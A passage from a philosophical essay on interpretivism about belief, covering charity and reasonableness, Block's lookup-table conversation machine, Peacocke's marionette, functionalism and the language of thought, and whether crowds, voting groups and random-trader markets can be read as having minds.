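On the bubble interpretation, Ana still meets the requirements of structural rationality. Her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. She has always given zero credence to a world beyond her bubble, so nothing she sees inside it can make her revise this. Naturalness doesn't obviously rule out the interpretation either, since emptiness is a simple enough idea. Williams at first concluded that the extra constraints on offer, including Lewis's, didn't work, and that so much indeterminacy was unacceptable because content could then no longer serve the purposes people need it for.

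Williams answers that the correct interpretation is the one that makes the subject most reasonable, which takes more than coherence. Whenever Ana has turned a corner, she has found more street. A reasonable person with that history believes that there are streets she hasn't seen, so the bubble interpretation makes her unreasonable on this point for her entire life. It also replaces her concern for her sister with an interest in counters and telephone voices, which are very strange things to care about for their own sake.

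Williams sides here with Lewis against Davidson, whose interpreter tries to make people believe what is true and love what is good. On Williams's reading of Lewis, an interpreter gains nothing by attributing a true belief that the person has no grounds for. If Ana opens the fridge after her flatmate has secretly finished the milk, interpreting her as believing that there is none left gives her a true belief, but it also makes her unreasonable and leaves her with no good reason for opening the fridge.

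One may ask why facts about Ana's mind should depend on what is reasonable when facts about molecules don't. Brouwer and colleagues reply that attributions of attitudes aim to explain by showing what reasons a person had, and an interpretation that makes the person more reasonable gives a better explanation of that kind. If we only want the physical causes of her movements, we can use biology or chemistry.

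### Reasonable by whose standards?

If the correct interpretation is the one that makes a subject most reasonable, interpreters may read their own standards of reasonableness into everyone they interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence that these standards vary. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Another asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which a common pattern of preferences violates expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that an interpretation of someone reveals a good deal about the interpreter's culture, personality and recent history.

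Williams takes the worry seriously and illustrates it with an imaginary people, the metricians, who report lengths without a unit. They say that a table's length is 2, where others would say 2 metres. Their practice works, and they can explain how it connects the number to the table. But nothing special links the table to the number 2, as neighbours who measure in feet could tell them. The metricians' talk is parochial because it depends on an arbitrary choice of unit that they haven't noticed. Williams asks whether talk of belief is parochial in the same way. If it is, perhaps humans' relation to the things in front of their eyes is no more interesting than their relation to small furry creatures in another galaxy.

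Williams tests for parochialism by asking what a concept is for. A feature is arbitrary if one could change it and still achieve the concept's purpose, as the metricians could by switching to feet. Williams thinks one purpose of attributing attitudes is to find out whom one can engage by offering reasons, in a joint inquiry or project. Only someone who is at least somewhat rational will respond to reasons in the right way. Charity therefore passes the test, while an appeal to causation or naturalness may not, since it is harder to say what people would lose by using a different relation.

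This is a good defence of requiring *some* responsiveness to reasons, but a weaker defence of always choosing whichever interpretation is most reasonable by human standards. Imagine an intelligent alien that spends its life polishing a single stone, going without food and company to do so. It may simply want the stone to be smooth, though a human interpreter might look for a more sensible purpose, such as making an offering to a god or selling the stone for a high price. People could still reason with an alien that only wanted a smooth stone, because it would listen to advice about better cloths and ignore offers of money. The aim of reasoning with the alien therefore gives no reason to prefer the interpretation on which it is pious.

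The defence seems stronger for beliefs than for desires. A creature that learned nothing from experience would be hard to predict or reason with on any interpretation, whereas a creature may want almost anything and still pursue it intelligently. Requiring rational belief may be enough, because assumptions about belief do a lot to settle desire. If Ann believes roughly what her eyes tell her and plans passably well, the interpreter can tell from the turns she takes whether she wants to reach the bank, without assuming that banks are a sensible thing to want. The perverse stroller and the Ana who lives in a bubble fail on belief, and Ann's mirror image fails on planning.

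### Where to set the standard

The remaining difficulty is how much rationality to require. Ana says she wants to lose weight, but she eats cake most evenings. On one interpretation, she wants to lose weight and is weak-willed. On another, she wants cake more than she wants to be thinner and does exactly as she pleases. A loose standard of rationality allows both interpretations and leaves it indeterminate which is correct. A strict standard allows only the second, which makes it impossible for Ana to be weak-willed. Economists who infer preferences directly from choices have a similar problem. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, someone who fails to achieve a goal within reach did not necessarily want to fail.

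Tightening the substantive standard enough to exclude unreasonable beliefs would exclude real believers. Consider a man who believes, against all his evidence, that his neighbours are poisoning the water. He buys bottled water, keeps his windows shut and has called the police twice. These acts make sense only if he has this unreasonable belief, so an interpreter who refuses to attribute it cannot explain them. But a standard loose enough to include him would also allow more of the strange interpretations it was meant to exclude.

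Much of this trade-off arises from using rationality as a threshold, whereas Brouwer and colleagues use it to rank interpretations. For them, the best interpretation avoids attributing *gratuitous* irrationality, and they weigh this against theoretical virtues such as simplicity. The man with the bottled water still counts as deluded because every other interpretation explains him worse. Ana can be weak-willed if that best fits what she says, her regret the next morning and her habit of hiding the biscuits from herself. Ranking excludes nothing from having beliefs, so it can't wrongly exclude real believers. For the same reason, it can't answer the liberality objection, since the best interpretation of the lectern makes it perfectly rational. Ranking can also produce ties, and Brouwer and colleagues would take too many of them as a sign that the theory needs better criteria or more evidence.

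A ranking by reasonableness also presupposes a fact about what evidence the subject has. Suppose Karl is standing in a field. The exact number of blades of grass is in some sense in front of him, yet nobody would call him unreasonable for having no opinion about it, because he doesn't take it in. Brouwer and colleagues therefore have their interpreter start with a description of Karl's evidence and choices that is already in terms of what he perceives and intends. They acknowledge that something else must explain where that description comes from, and Williams supplies a separate theory to explain it. What Karl takes in depends on how his senses and brain work, so an interpretivist who looks only at his behaviour may be unable to say what it would be reasonable for him to believe.

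## Internal structure as a requirement on having attitudes

If what Karl takes in depends on how his brain works, then facts about his internal structure help to determine what he believes. Some philosophers go further and hold that such facts help to determine whether something has beliefs at all. Dennett seems to leave no room for this, since he holds that being a believer is just being predictable by the intentional strategy. His critics respond with examples of things that behave just as people do but have the wrong internal structure for belief.

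### A puppet, a table and a tinfoil man

In 1983 Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body without a brain. As Strohmaier describes the case, a radio transmitter controls the body's nerves, and a computer on Mars works out what the body should do. The body behaves like an ordinary human being, so the intentional strategy can be used to predict its behavior as reliably as anyone's. It therefore counts as a believer by Dennett's test, but Peacocke thinks it is only a marionette.

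Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine that converses without outside control, by looking up replies in stored conversations. The number of conversations that people could type within an hour is vast but finite, because English has finitely many words. Programmers go through them and keep those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To make the replies convincing, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence *A*, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with *A*, picks one and types its second sentence, *B*. If the person answers with *C*, the machine looks for conversations that begin with *A*, *B*, *C*, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

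Block concludes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means the possession of thought or reason, so if he is right, the machine presumably has no beliefs either. He adds that the restriction to typing doesn't matter. An intelligent being could have eyes that deliver only grids of black and white dots, and it could receive only finitely many such grids in a given time. Programmers could in principle list a sensible movement for every possible sequence of grids, and so build a robot that acts like a person in every situation.

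William Lycan's tinfoil man, from 1987, is a similar case, a figure that acts like a person but has nothing resembling a mind inside. Lycan used it against behaviourism, but Bryce Huebner has pointed out that it counts equally against interpretivism.

All three examples challenge only the "if" half of Dennett's first biconditional, the claim that a system is a believer if the intentional strategy predicts it well. The tinfoil man challenges this claim directly. The marionette challenges an assumption behind it, that the attitudes in the best interpretation of a body's behaviour belong to that body. Block challenges the assumption that two systems alike in everything they do and would do must be alike in their attitudes. An interpretivist can't answer Block by appealing to dispositions, because Block's machine has a reply for whatever the person might have typed.

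The remedies for lecterns and thermostats don't exclude the marionette or Block's machine either. Attributing beliefs to the marionette improves prediction as much as attributing them to Ana does. The same is true of Block's machine, because one can't predict anything from the rule "find the conversation so far and type the next line" without the list, which is astronomically long. Since the list contains only sensible replies, the machine also easily passes a test of rationality.

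Block allows that a believer could work differently from humans. He imagines Martians who trade with people and write for their journals, but whose psychology turns out to be very different. One species might reason directly with sentences of its language, while the other first translates them into a code that displays their logical form. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that such Martians are intelligent. He claims only that at least one kind of processing rules out intelligence, and that looking up the answer is of that kind. He compares the machine to Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But Block thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent if it borrowed from no one and its table had come into existence by cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as elementary.

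### Accepting the verdict

An interpretivist can accept that there is a believer in Peacocke's example of the marionette, a body controlled by a computer on Mars, but deny that the believer is the body. In Dennett's story "Where Am I?", surgeons put his brain in a vat in Houston, and it controls his body by radio while the body works underground in Tulsa. There is clearly still a believer in this story. If the computer on Mars does what a brain does, the believer may be the computer, or the computer and body together. Peacocke would then be right that the body is a puppet, much as Block is right that a two-way radio has no ability of its own to make the sensible remarks it transmits.

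This answer is plausible. It requires a small change to interpretivism, so that attitudes belong to the system that produces the behaviour rather than to whatever displays it. But an interpreter has to trace the causes of the behaviour to find out which system that is, so attributing attitudes already depends on facts about mechanism.

Block's machine is harder to handle in this way, since no signal from the person typing reaches the programmers. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that the machine's intelligence can't be dismissed out of hand. Suppose that a computer program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, apart perhaps from her conscious experience. In an hour the program can go through only finitely many states, and it will almost certainly never be in the same state twice. One can therefore draw everything it might do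 in that hour as a tree that branches wherever the other person could type something different. This tree contains the same information as Block's table. McDermott holds that automatic rules for rewriting programs could turn the model into the table, so one should grant this "optimised" version whatever mental states one grants the model. He thinks people resist this because they look at the trivial program that searches the table, when they should compare a person with the table as a whole.

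McDermott's own account of how *not* to make the table counts against this conclusion. He excludes tables written by actors. If an actor types Bertha's replies live, he argues, the thinking is the actor's. The thinking is still the actors' if a crowd of them records replies to every possible next remark, stays two remarks ahead, or records every conversation before the test begins, because delay doesn't turn their thoughts into the machine's. But the rewriting rules also have to determine what Bertha would say to every possible remark. If they do this by running the model, the thinking takes place while the table is being made, and the table is a recording of it. McDermott would have to show that the rules can get Bertha's answers without going through anything equivalent to her thoughts, which seems unlikely.

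*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but locates the defect in its linguistic behaviour, not in its processes. If so, the example doesn't count against judging intelligence by behaviour alone. The defect might be that the machine knows nothing about this morning's news, or that it stops after an hour. Block had considered both points. The programmers could imitate an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for 25 years, and they could make the table long enough for a human lifetime, which is as long as any person could converse. Block points out that the claim that people *could* go on indefinitely if nothing interfered sets aside boredom, memory limits and the like, and so relies on a theory of their mental mechanisms.

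### Too large and too slow

A blunter reply is that nothing like this could exist. Block quotes an old estimate that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

Storing one reply to each remark, instead of every sensible conversation, reduces the number of conversations to store. If the interrogator produces 50 of the sentences, only those 50 multiply the possibilities, which gives about 10<sup>750</sup> conversations.

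McDermott's estimate is more careful. He lets the interrogator type up to 500 characters per turn, mostly using the 10,000 most common words, and gets about 3.3 × 10<sup>367</sup> possible remarks at each turn. Fifty turns give roughly (10<sup>367</sup>)<sup>50</sup>, or 10<sup>18,350</sup>, points in the tree. (McDermott writes 10<sup>17,500</sup>, which seems to be a slip and makes no difference to his argument.) The observable universe has a volume of about 2 × 10<sup>185</sup> cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any particle, so it could not hold even the replies to a single turn.

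A radio signal takes at least three minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so the marionette would need at least six minutes to answer a question or step out of the way of a car. But the computer could be in the next room, and its program could be of a reasonable size, so the appeal to physical limits works only against the table.

Block answers that his machine needs only to be logically possible, because the view he is attacking is about what intelligence is. He also considers a suggestion from Dennett, who proposed in discussion that intelligence is the ability to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. In such an explosion, each additional step of a task multiplies the resources needed. Block makes three objections:

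- The amendment is a condition on how a system produces its behaviour, and so concedes his main point.
- It is ambiguous. If a system need only *postpone* the explosion, some variant of the machine might manage that for long enough. If it has to *avoid* the explosion altogether, people may fail too, since their brains may only postpone it.
- It doesn't exclude a computer that imitates someone by calculating the paths of all the particles in the person's body. Such a computer solves the same equations over and over, without any explosion, and Block thinks that it arguably isn't intelligent.

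The first of these is right, but it is less damaging to Dennett than it looks. Dennett argues that having beliefs is entirely a matter of being predictable, and he says in the same paper that this puts "a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer". He could derive this constraint from interpretivism and physics together. Under interpretivism, a believer must be predictable across a huge range of situations, and a system that achieved this by storing the answers would be too large to be physically possible. Anyone who meets a real machine that converses well for an hour can therefore infer that it does more than look up its replies.

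The remaining disagreement is over whether belief consists in predictability or whether predictability is only a reliable sign of it. Block also argues that if sensible responses and intelligence go together in the actual world, there should be an explanation of why. If the explanation is that intelligence requires a certain cognitive structure, and that creatures with that structure can respond sensibly, then he thinks we should identify intelligence with the structure. This seems the more natural conclusion, though someone who regards belief as a concept made for ordinary life may not care what it implies about impossible machines.

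### Empty heads

Bruno Mölder is an interpretivist of this last kind, since he lets the community's standards settle which attributions are correct. Mölder (2018), in *Précis of Mind Ascribed*, adds that an ascription should fit the person's behaviour, surroundings, background and other ascribable states about as coherently as possible. In his 2010 book he admits that predictive success isn't enough. As Strohmaier explains, Mölder answers the marionette case by saying that ordinary psychology also limits *which objects* have attitudes. It is part of the practice that people have beliefs and lecterns don't, and that things with empty heads aren't serious candidates.

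It is an empirical question whether ordinary psychology contains such a rule, and the evidence is mixed. Mölder (2018), in *Mind Re-ascribed*, cites experiments in which people readily ascribed beliefs and intentions to robots, groups and ghosts, but were more reluctant to ascribe pain to robots or groups. He infers that having a brain isn't necessary for every kind of mental state. So it is unclear why the marionette should be excluded. People might withdraw their ascriptions on learning that its head was empty, but they might instead decide that its mind was located on Mars.

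The restriction also fits awkwardly with Mölder's comparison, following Dennett, of mental states with dust. Science couldn't discover that dust was really something else, because dust has no hidden nature. Likewise, he argues, factors that never show up in ordinary practice can't overrule the ordinary criteria for belief. A person who meets those criteria for wanting to watch a baseball game can't fail to want it because they lack some covert property. But having a radio receiver in place of a brain also seems to be a covert property, at least until surgery reveals it. Mölder could reply that ordinary people would treat the receiver as a reason to revise their judgement once they knew about it. Then the verdict depends on how people would react, and he has still given no reason why they should react that way.

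### What has to be inside

The examples show at most what a believer can't be like inside. The weakest positive requirement is the functionalist one, that some internal state plays the belief's causal role. Strohmaier describes the usual way to define such a role without using words like "belief" and "desire": take a theory that contains them, replace each with a variable, and say that something fills the variables. In a toy version, Ana believes that there is milk in the fridge if and only if

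$$\exists x\,\exists y\,[\,\text{seeing milk in the fridge causes } x,\ \text{a cup of black coffee causes } y,$$
$$x \text{ and } y \text{ together cause a walk to the fridge, and Ana is in } x\,]$$

A serious version would list many more causes and effects. It still wouldn't mention neurons, so a Martian could satisfy it.

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block says that functionalists accuse behaviourism of "liberalism", which is the liberality objection under another name. Functionalists require a system to have internal states that causally connect its inputs to its behaviour. This requirement excludes the marionette's body, because if the body sees milk on Monday and goes to the fridge on Tuesday, the state that connects the two events is on Mars. But it doesn't exclude the thermostat, whose metal strip bends because the room is cold and turns on the heat by bending. An interpretivist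 can therefore combine this requirement with predictive gain, which excludes the thermostat but not the marionette.

Block's table may also satisfy the requirement. Suppose the interrogator types that his name is Pradeep. This puts the machine in a new state, a particular position in its table, which will make it answer "Pradeep" if he later asks for his name.

The table fails a stronger requirement, that each belief be a separate state that can cause acts. McDermott mentions the obvious way to shorten the table, which is to store the name in one place, a register, and consult it when needed. The register can then contribute to a greeting, a joke about the name and the answer to a direct question. The table instead has separate branches for Pradeep, Fred and Michio, and no part is common to all the points at which the machine "knows" that the name is Pradeep. This makes more definite what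 Block says the machine lacks, which he calls "richness" of processing. He suggests that richness may involve general principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he can't say much more.

If attitudes are separate internal states, there can also be a fact about which one caused an action when behaviour leaves this open. Suppose Ana wants milk and also wants to see whether any cake is left, and either desire would have sent her to the fridge. If the desires are separate states, it can be a fact that only the first one did so today. Mölder denies that attitudes have causal powers of this kind. On his account, explaining Ana's walk by her desire implies that something in her brain caused the walk, but not that any particular thing in her brain was the desire. One of his reasons is that functional roles aren't genuine physical properties. In a review of *Mind Ascribed* for *Notre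 Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a self-described representationalist replies that, by that standard, being a mitochondrion isn't a genuine physical property either, yet nobody proposes interpretivism about mitochondria.

The strongest requirement is that beliefs be sentences in a language of thought, a hypothesis that Jerry Fodor set out in 1975. A mental sentence about the milk counts as Ana's belief if it is stored in a way that makes her reasoning rely on it. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn later argued that the hypothesis explains why people who can think one thought can also think related ones. Anyone who can think that Ana loves Bea, for example, can also think that Bea loves Ana, as one would expect if the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order. A look-up table could contain an entry for one thought and not the other.

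Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defend a view of this type in "Against Dispositionalism" (2018). They argue that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that psychology's generalisations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine which relation belief is. One such generalisation comes from research on cognitive dissonance. In a 1959 experiment, people did a boring task and were then paid to tell someone else it was fun. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20, apparently because they had less of an excuse for lying. An interpreter who expects people to believe what their evidence supports wouldn't have predicted this. In 2023, with Nicolas Porot, they argued that sentence-like representations explain findings about vision, infants, animals and unconscious reasoning.

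The dissonance finding is a problem for an interpreter who relies on rationality alone. It is less of a problem for the best-theory reading, since the best theory of Ana's behaviour can include her tendency to talk herself into things. The evidence for sentence-like representations is about how humans and some animals work. Requiring such representations of all believers would imply that Block's Martians lack beliefs if their brains use something else, which is the chauvinism he warns against.

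Making any strong inner requirement part of what belief is carries a further risk. As Stich explains, Dennett wanted to protect people's status as believers from discoveries about the brain. If beliefs must be separate states and neuroscientists find none, nobody has ever believed anything. Block gives a good answer to a similar worry about intelligence. If people turned out to work like his machine, he might have to admit that the machine was intelligent, but the evidence is overwhelmingly against people working that way. The risk is small for a modest inner requirement and larger for Fodor's.

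### The queen that comes out early

In "A Cure for the Common Code", Dennett recalls the designer of a chess program telling him that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful, because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant "get the queen out early".

A chess program might score positions by adding 0.05 for every move it has available. Bringing out the queen might give it ten extra moves, worth 0.5, and bringing out a knight might give it three, worth 0.15. The program will bring out its queen again and again, although none of its instructions is specifically about queens.

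Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that his theory requires a mental sentence only for attitudes that occur as steps in a process of thought. The program explicitly represents the board and calculates with those representations, but the rules it follows need not be explicitly represented. This distinction is fair, but it groups many ordinary beliefs with the rules. Ana believes that fridges are smaller than cathedrals, for example, though she has probably never had that thought.

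Dennett also thinks stored sentences seem like a good model of belief because people have to put their attitudes into words. A customer who orders baked beans would be surprised if the waiter asked how many, but speaking constantly requires this kind of precision, and people comply without noticing. They then have a desire as specific as the sentence they uttered, and it is easy to suppose it was that specific all along. Dennett regards attitudes made specific in this way as special cases, and unreliable models for other beliefs and desires.

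So an interpretivist can require inner representations without requiring one for each attitude. The chess program is disposed to bring out its queen because of other states that it really has and uses, whereas Block's table has no such states.

### What makes an inner state a representation

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan says that representations are physical states with causal powers and that they have content. A brain scan or a circuit diagram can reveal the physical states and their causal powers, but it isn't obvious how an inner state gets its content.

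Dennett answers that we first find that the intentional strategy works on something, and then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations. Fodor would expect the reverse order, in which we find representations inside something and then conclude that it has beliefs. Dennett claims that what makes an inner feature a representation "could only be" its role in regulating the behaviour of an intentional system. If he is right, a requirement on inner structure can't replace interpretation, because one has to interpret the whole system to tell whether it meets the requirement.

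The words "could only be" are too strong. Some philosophers hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and one might establish that function by studying the state's causes and evolutionary history. But Dennett is right that carrying information isn't enough for representation. A tree's rings carry information about its age but represent nothing to the tree, because it makes no use of them. Any account that adds a condition about use will have to describe what the system does with the state, and will then be close to Dennett's.

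Hilary Putnam raised a more radical doubt in 1988. Cognitive scientists often say that the mind is the software of the brain, a slogan that Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, sets out to explain. Putnam argued that almost any physical object runs almost any software. Take a simple program that alternates between two states, *A* and *B*, and a rock warming in the sun, which passes through the physical states *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>3</sub> and *r*<sub>4</sub>. Define

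$$A = r_1 \text{ or } r_3, \qquad B = r_2 \text{ or } r_4$$

The rock now goes from *A* to *B* to *A* to *B*, and each state causes the next. The same construction works for an hour's run of a program that models Ana's mind, as long as the rock never returns to an earlier physical state. If having beliefs only required going through the right sequence of inner states, rocks would have Ana's beliefs, and functionalism would be too liberal about what has beliefs, even more so than behaviourism.

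David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a real implementation must also have the right counterfactual behavior. A program specifies what would happen in every state and for every input, including those that never occur. If someone had told Ana that the milk was finished, her model would have moved to a different state. Putnam's mapping doesn't specify what the rock would have done in other circumstances.

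Chalmers saw that this isn't quite enough, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached can satisfy all the counterfactuals for any program that takes no input. The dial can record where the program started, and the clock can count the steps. He therefore also required that if a program's state has many parts, the physical system must have separate parts corresponding to them. A program with 300 yes-or-no registers has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, and the physical system would have to change in the right way from each of them. Very few objects could do this by accident. The condition also distinguishes a model of Aunt Bertha's mind from Block's table, because the model has many changing parts and the table has only its current position.

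### Relabelling the inside

Chalmers's reply saves inner structure from triviality, but a structure doesn't come with labels that give its contents. Suppose surgeons look inside Ann, who turns towards the bank, and find two registers. The first is up when she sees the bank on the left and down when she sees it on the right. The second is always up. If the two registers match, she turns left, and otherwise she turns right. Both of these readings fit:

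| | Seeker | Perverse stroller |
|---|---|---|
| First register up | The bank is on the left | The bank is on the right |
| First register down | The bank is on the right | The bank is on the left |
| Second register up | Wants to reach the bank | Wants to avoid the bank |

The states, their causes, their effects and all the counterfactuals are the same in both columns. One can choose the seeker by adding the rule that a state is about whatever normally causes it. The rule is reasonable, but it is close to the assumption that Ann believes roughly what she sees, which an interpreter who didn't look inside her head also had to make.

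Looking inside a person excludes some rival interpretations. On one of Armstrong and Mindermann's interpretations, Ann wants only to make exactly the turns she makes. If that desire had to be a separate state listing the turns, the surgeons would have found the list. They could also find out whether Ana went to the fridge for the milk or for the cake, much as the members of a committee may know what it decided when its public acts don't settle the matter.

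But a requirement on internal structure doesn't rule out the interpretation on which Ann loathes the bank and plans badly. Suppose her brain assigns a voltage to each road and a mechanism selects the road with the higher voltage. One interpreter says that the voltage measures how much she likes where the road leads and that the mechanism picks the best option. Another says that it measures how much she dislikes where the road leads and that the mechanism picks the worst. Both interpretations fit the same wiring, and we still rule out the second by assuming that people don't defeat their own purposes nearly all the time.

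## Crowds and markets that can be read as having minds

People warm the planet by burning coal, oil and gas. Strohmaier points out that an observer could roughly predict humanity's behaviour by attributing to it an intention to raise the global temperature. Yet he thinks humanity is not an agent, and certainly not one that intends global warming. Nobody organised humanity to pursue anything. But humanity does a great deal, unlike the lectern, and it exists, unlike Block's table, so an interpretivist can't dismiss the example as trivial or impossible.

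List and Pettit's standards of rationality are supposed to rule out attributing this intention to humanity, since humanity sometimes acts against it, for example by closing coal plants. Strohmaier expects most other intentions one might attribute to humanity to fail in the same way.

This argument seems too quick, because a few conflicting acts don't show that a system lacks an intention. Ana wants to lose weight, yet she eats cake most evenings. A better reason to deny that humanity intends to warm the planet is that a rival description predicts more. If humanity wanted a hotter planet, it could release industrial gases that trap thousands of times as much heat, weight for weight, as carbon dioxide. It would also keep its coal plants running after other sources of power became cheaper. The rival description is that people want electricity, heating and transport, and usually buy whatever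 costs least. It predicts the emissions, and also that coal plants will close where another source is cheaper. Attributing an intention to warm the planet therefore doesn't improve our predictions, and one can reject it without demanding perfect coherence.

The rival description still mentions wants, but only those of individual people. "Humanity wants cheap energy" summarizes those wants, just as "the crowd wanted to get out of the rain" does, and doesn't imply that there is an additional mind.

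Deborah Tollefsen, another interpretivist about groups, adds Davidson's requirement that an agent must produce speech that others can interpret. Humanity as a whole has never said anything, so it fails this requirement, but so do dogs and infants. Davidson accepted that consequence, but an interpretivist who thinks that dogs have beliefs needs another way to exclude humanity.

### Three friends and no ranking

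A crowd can also have a pattern of choice that none of its members has. Suppose Ana, Bea and Carl decide by majority vote how to spend an evening, and rank the options as follows.

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cinema | Dinner | Walk |
| Bea | Dinner | Walk | Cinema |
| Carl | Walk | Cinema | Dinner |

Ana and Carl prefer the cinema to dinner, so the cinema beats dinner by two votes to one. Ana and Bea give dinner the same margin over a walk, and Bea and Carl give a walk the same margin over the cinema. A single ranking that fitted these votes would need at least one option that no other option beats, and there isn't one. In terms of utility, it would need

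$$u(\text{cinema}) > u(\text{dinner}) > u(\text{walk}) > u(\text{cinema})$$

which is impossible. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

If the friends vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, whichever option they leave out of the first vote wins. Saying that the group always wants the option it hears about last only redescribes this voting procedure, and it doesn't help an interpreter predict what the friends will do once they stop voting.

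Coherence therefore excludes this group only because of the preferences its members happen to have. Three people can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. If the friends' rankings were random, they would vote coherently on about 17 evenings out of 18. Coherence is even easier when the options lie along a line. If the friends are choosing a room temperature, and each prefers settings closer to a personal favourite, then the middle person's favourite beats every alternative. In both cases, the friends are organised just as they are when their votes cycle, so it would be strange if a change in Carl's preferences could give them a group mind.

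### Dice that add up to a sensible shopper

Markets raise the problem more sharply, because a market can behave coherently even when nobody in it does. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker modelled shoppers who spend all of a fixed budget but choose at random among the combinations of goods that would use it up. He found that on average they still buy less of a good when its price rises, just as rational shoppers usually do.

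Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, gives a short proof. Let *I* be a shopper's income, *p*<sub>x</sub> and *p*<sub>y</sub> the prices of two goods, and α the random share of income that goes on *x*. The shopper buys αI/*p*<sub>x</sub> of *x*. If the average of α is ᾱ, the average purchases are

$$\bar{x} = \frac{\bar{\alpha} I}{p_x}, \qquad \bar{y} = \frac{(1-\bar{\alpha}) I}{p_y}$$

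If the price of *x* doubles, the average amount halves. Becker had assumed that every point on the line was equally likely, but Peck shows that any distribution will do as long as ᾱ lies strictly between 0 and 1. These averages are also exactly what one rational consumer would buy whose utility function was

$$u(x, y) = x^{\bar{\alpha}}\, y^{1-\bar{\alpha}}$$

A person who chooses at random from Ana's two budgets for red and blue points breaks the consistency rule GARP one time in nine. A large crowd of such people takes, on average, 50 blue points and 25 red in the first round, and 25 blue and 50 red in the second. Each of these average bundles would have cost 125 per cent of the budget in the other round, so the crowd never turned down a bundle and then chose it. Averaging therefore makes the crowd satisfy GARP, although about one in nine of its members break it.

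*Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) traces this result to people's limited budgets. When onions get more expensive, the same money buys fewer of them, so even people who fill their baskets at random will on average take home fewer. The total would still fall even if different people chose in quite different ways. The essay concludes that downward-sloping demand depends on a fact about institutions, that people can't spend more than they have, and not on anyone's preferences.

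So a coherence requirement would count the dice-throwers, taken together, as a single rational consumer. A requirement of predictive gain would not, because the rule "divide a fixed share of the money by the price" predicts their average purchases as well as attributing any desire to the group does, and the rule is at least as simple.

### Markets of random traders

One might reply that real markets do something more impressive than obey the law of demand, since they tend to get goods to the people who value them most. Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much of this depends on the traders. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls teaching a course in which students wrote programs to trade in a laboratory market. The students asked him for a program to compete against, and he and Gode wrote one that was a single line long.

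In experiments Gode and Sunder published in 1993, six buyers and six sellers traded an unnamed good. Each buyer had a private value for each unit and earned that value minus the price. Each seller had a private cost for each unit and earned the price minus that cost. Anyone could call out a price at any time, and when a bid equaled or exceeded an offer, the two traded at whichever price had been called first.

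Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes how Gode and Sunder compared three kinds of trader under five different patterns of values and costs. In some markets the traders were graduate business students, and in others they were "unconstrained" programs, which named random prices between 1 and 200. In the rest they were "constrained" programs, which also named random prices but never one at which they would lose money. Neither kind of program learned or remembered anything.

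Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' total gains as a share of the largest possible gains. If a seller whose cost is 40 sells to a buyer who values the unit at 100, they gain 60 between them. If the unit goes instead to a buyer who values it at 60, the gain is 20 and efficiency is one third. The students and the constrained programs both reached about 99 per cent, while the unconstrained programs reached 90 per cent or less.

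The constrained programs do well because buyers with higher values can bid higher. Suppose sellers will sell a unit for about 85. A program with a value of 150 picks a bid above 85 about 43 per cent of the time, one with a value of 90 does so about 6 per cent of the time, and one with a value of 80 never does. The units therefore tend to go to the buyers who value them most, although no program is trying to bring this about.

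An observer could predict much of this by supposing that the market knows everyone's values and costs and wants to make the total gain as large as possible. But the observer could also suppose that the buyers who value the good most trade with the sellers whose costs are lowest until no profitable trade remains. This rule is about as simple and doesn't attribute an aim to the market. As with the thermostat, both descriptions fit the behaviour in ordinary cases.

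A market of random programs would respond to obstacles differently from an agent that wanted the largest total gain. If the organisers capped prices at a level that stopped most trades, the agent would look for a way round the cap, perhaps by arranging side payments, while the programs would carry on naming numbers. Human traders might well set up a black market, but each would do so to make money, and an observer who attributed that motive to the traders would have predicted it.

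Some economists think that Gode and Sunder understated their traders' rationality. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that refusing to trade at a loss is a form of rationality in the trader, since a market's organisers don't know what the good is worth to each buyer and so couldn't impose the refusal. They also deny that the programs' prices settle down. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 for the constrained programs, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that learned which offers others were likely to accept. The original model also assumes that traders keep drawing new prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that without this assumption, avoiding losses is no longer enough for efficiency, and learning helps a great deal.

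These criticisms seem right about human markets, but they don't support attributing a mind to the market. On their account, the market performs well because the traders are a little more intelligent, so an observer still doesn't need to attribute an aim to the market as a whole.

### A consumer whom nobody resembles

Economists often treat a whole market as a single "representative agent". Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, describe the market in standard theory as a scale model of this agent. If the representative-agent model works, it looks like an interpretation of the market as one large consumer with its own preferences.

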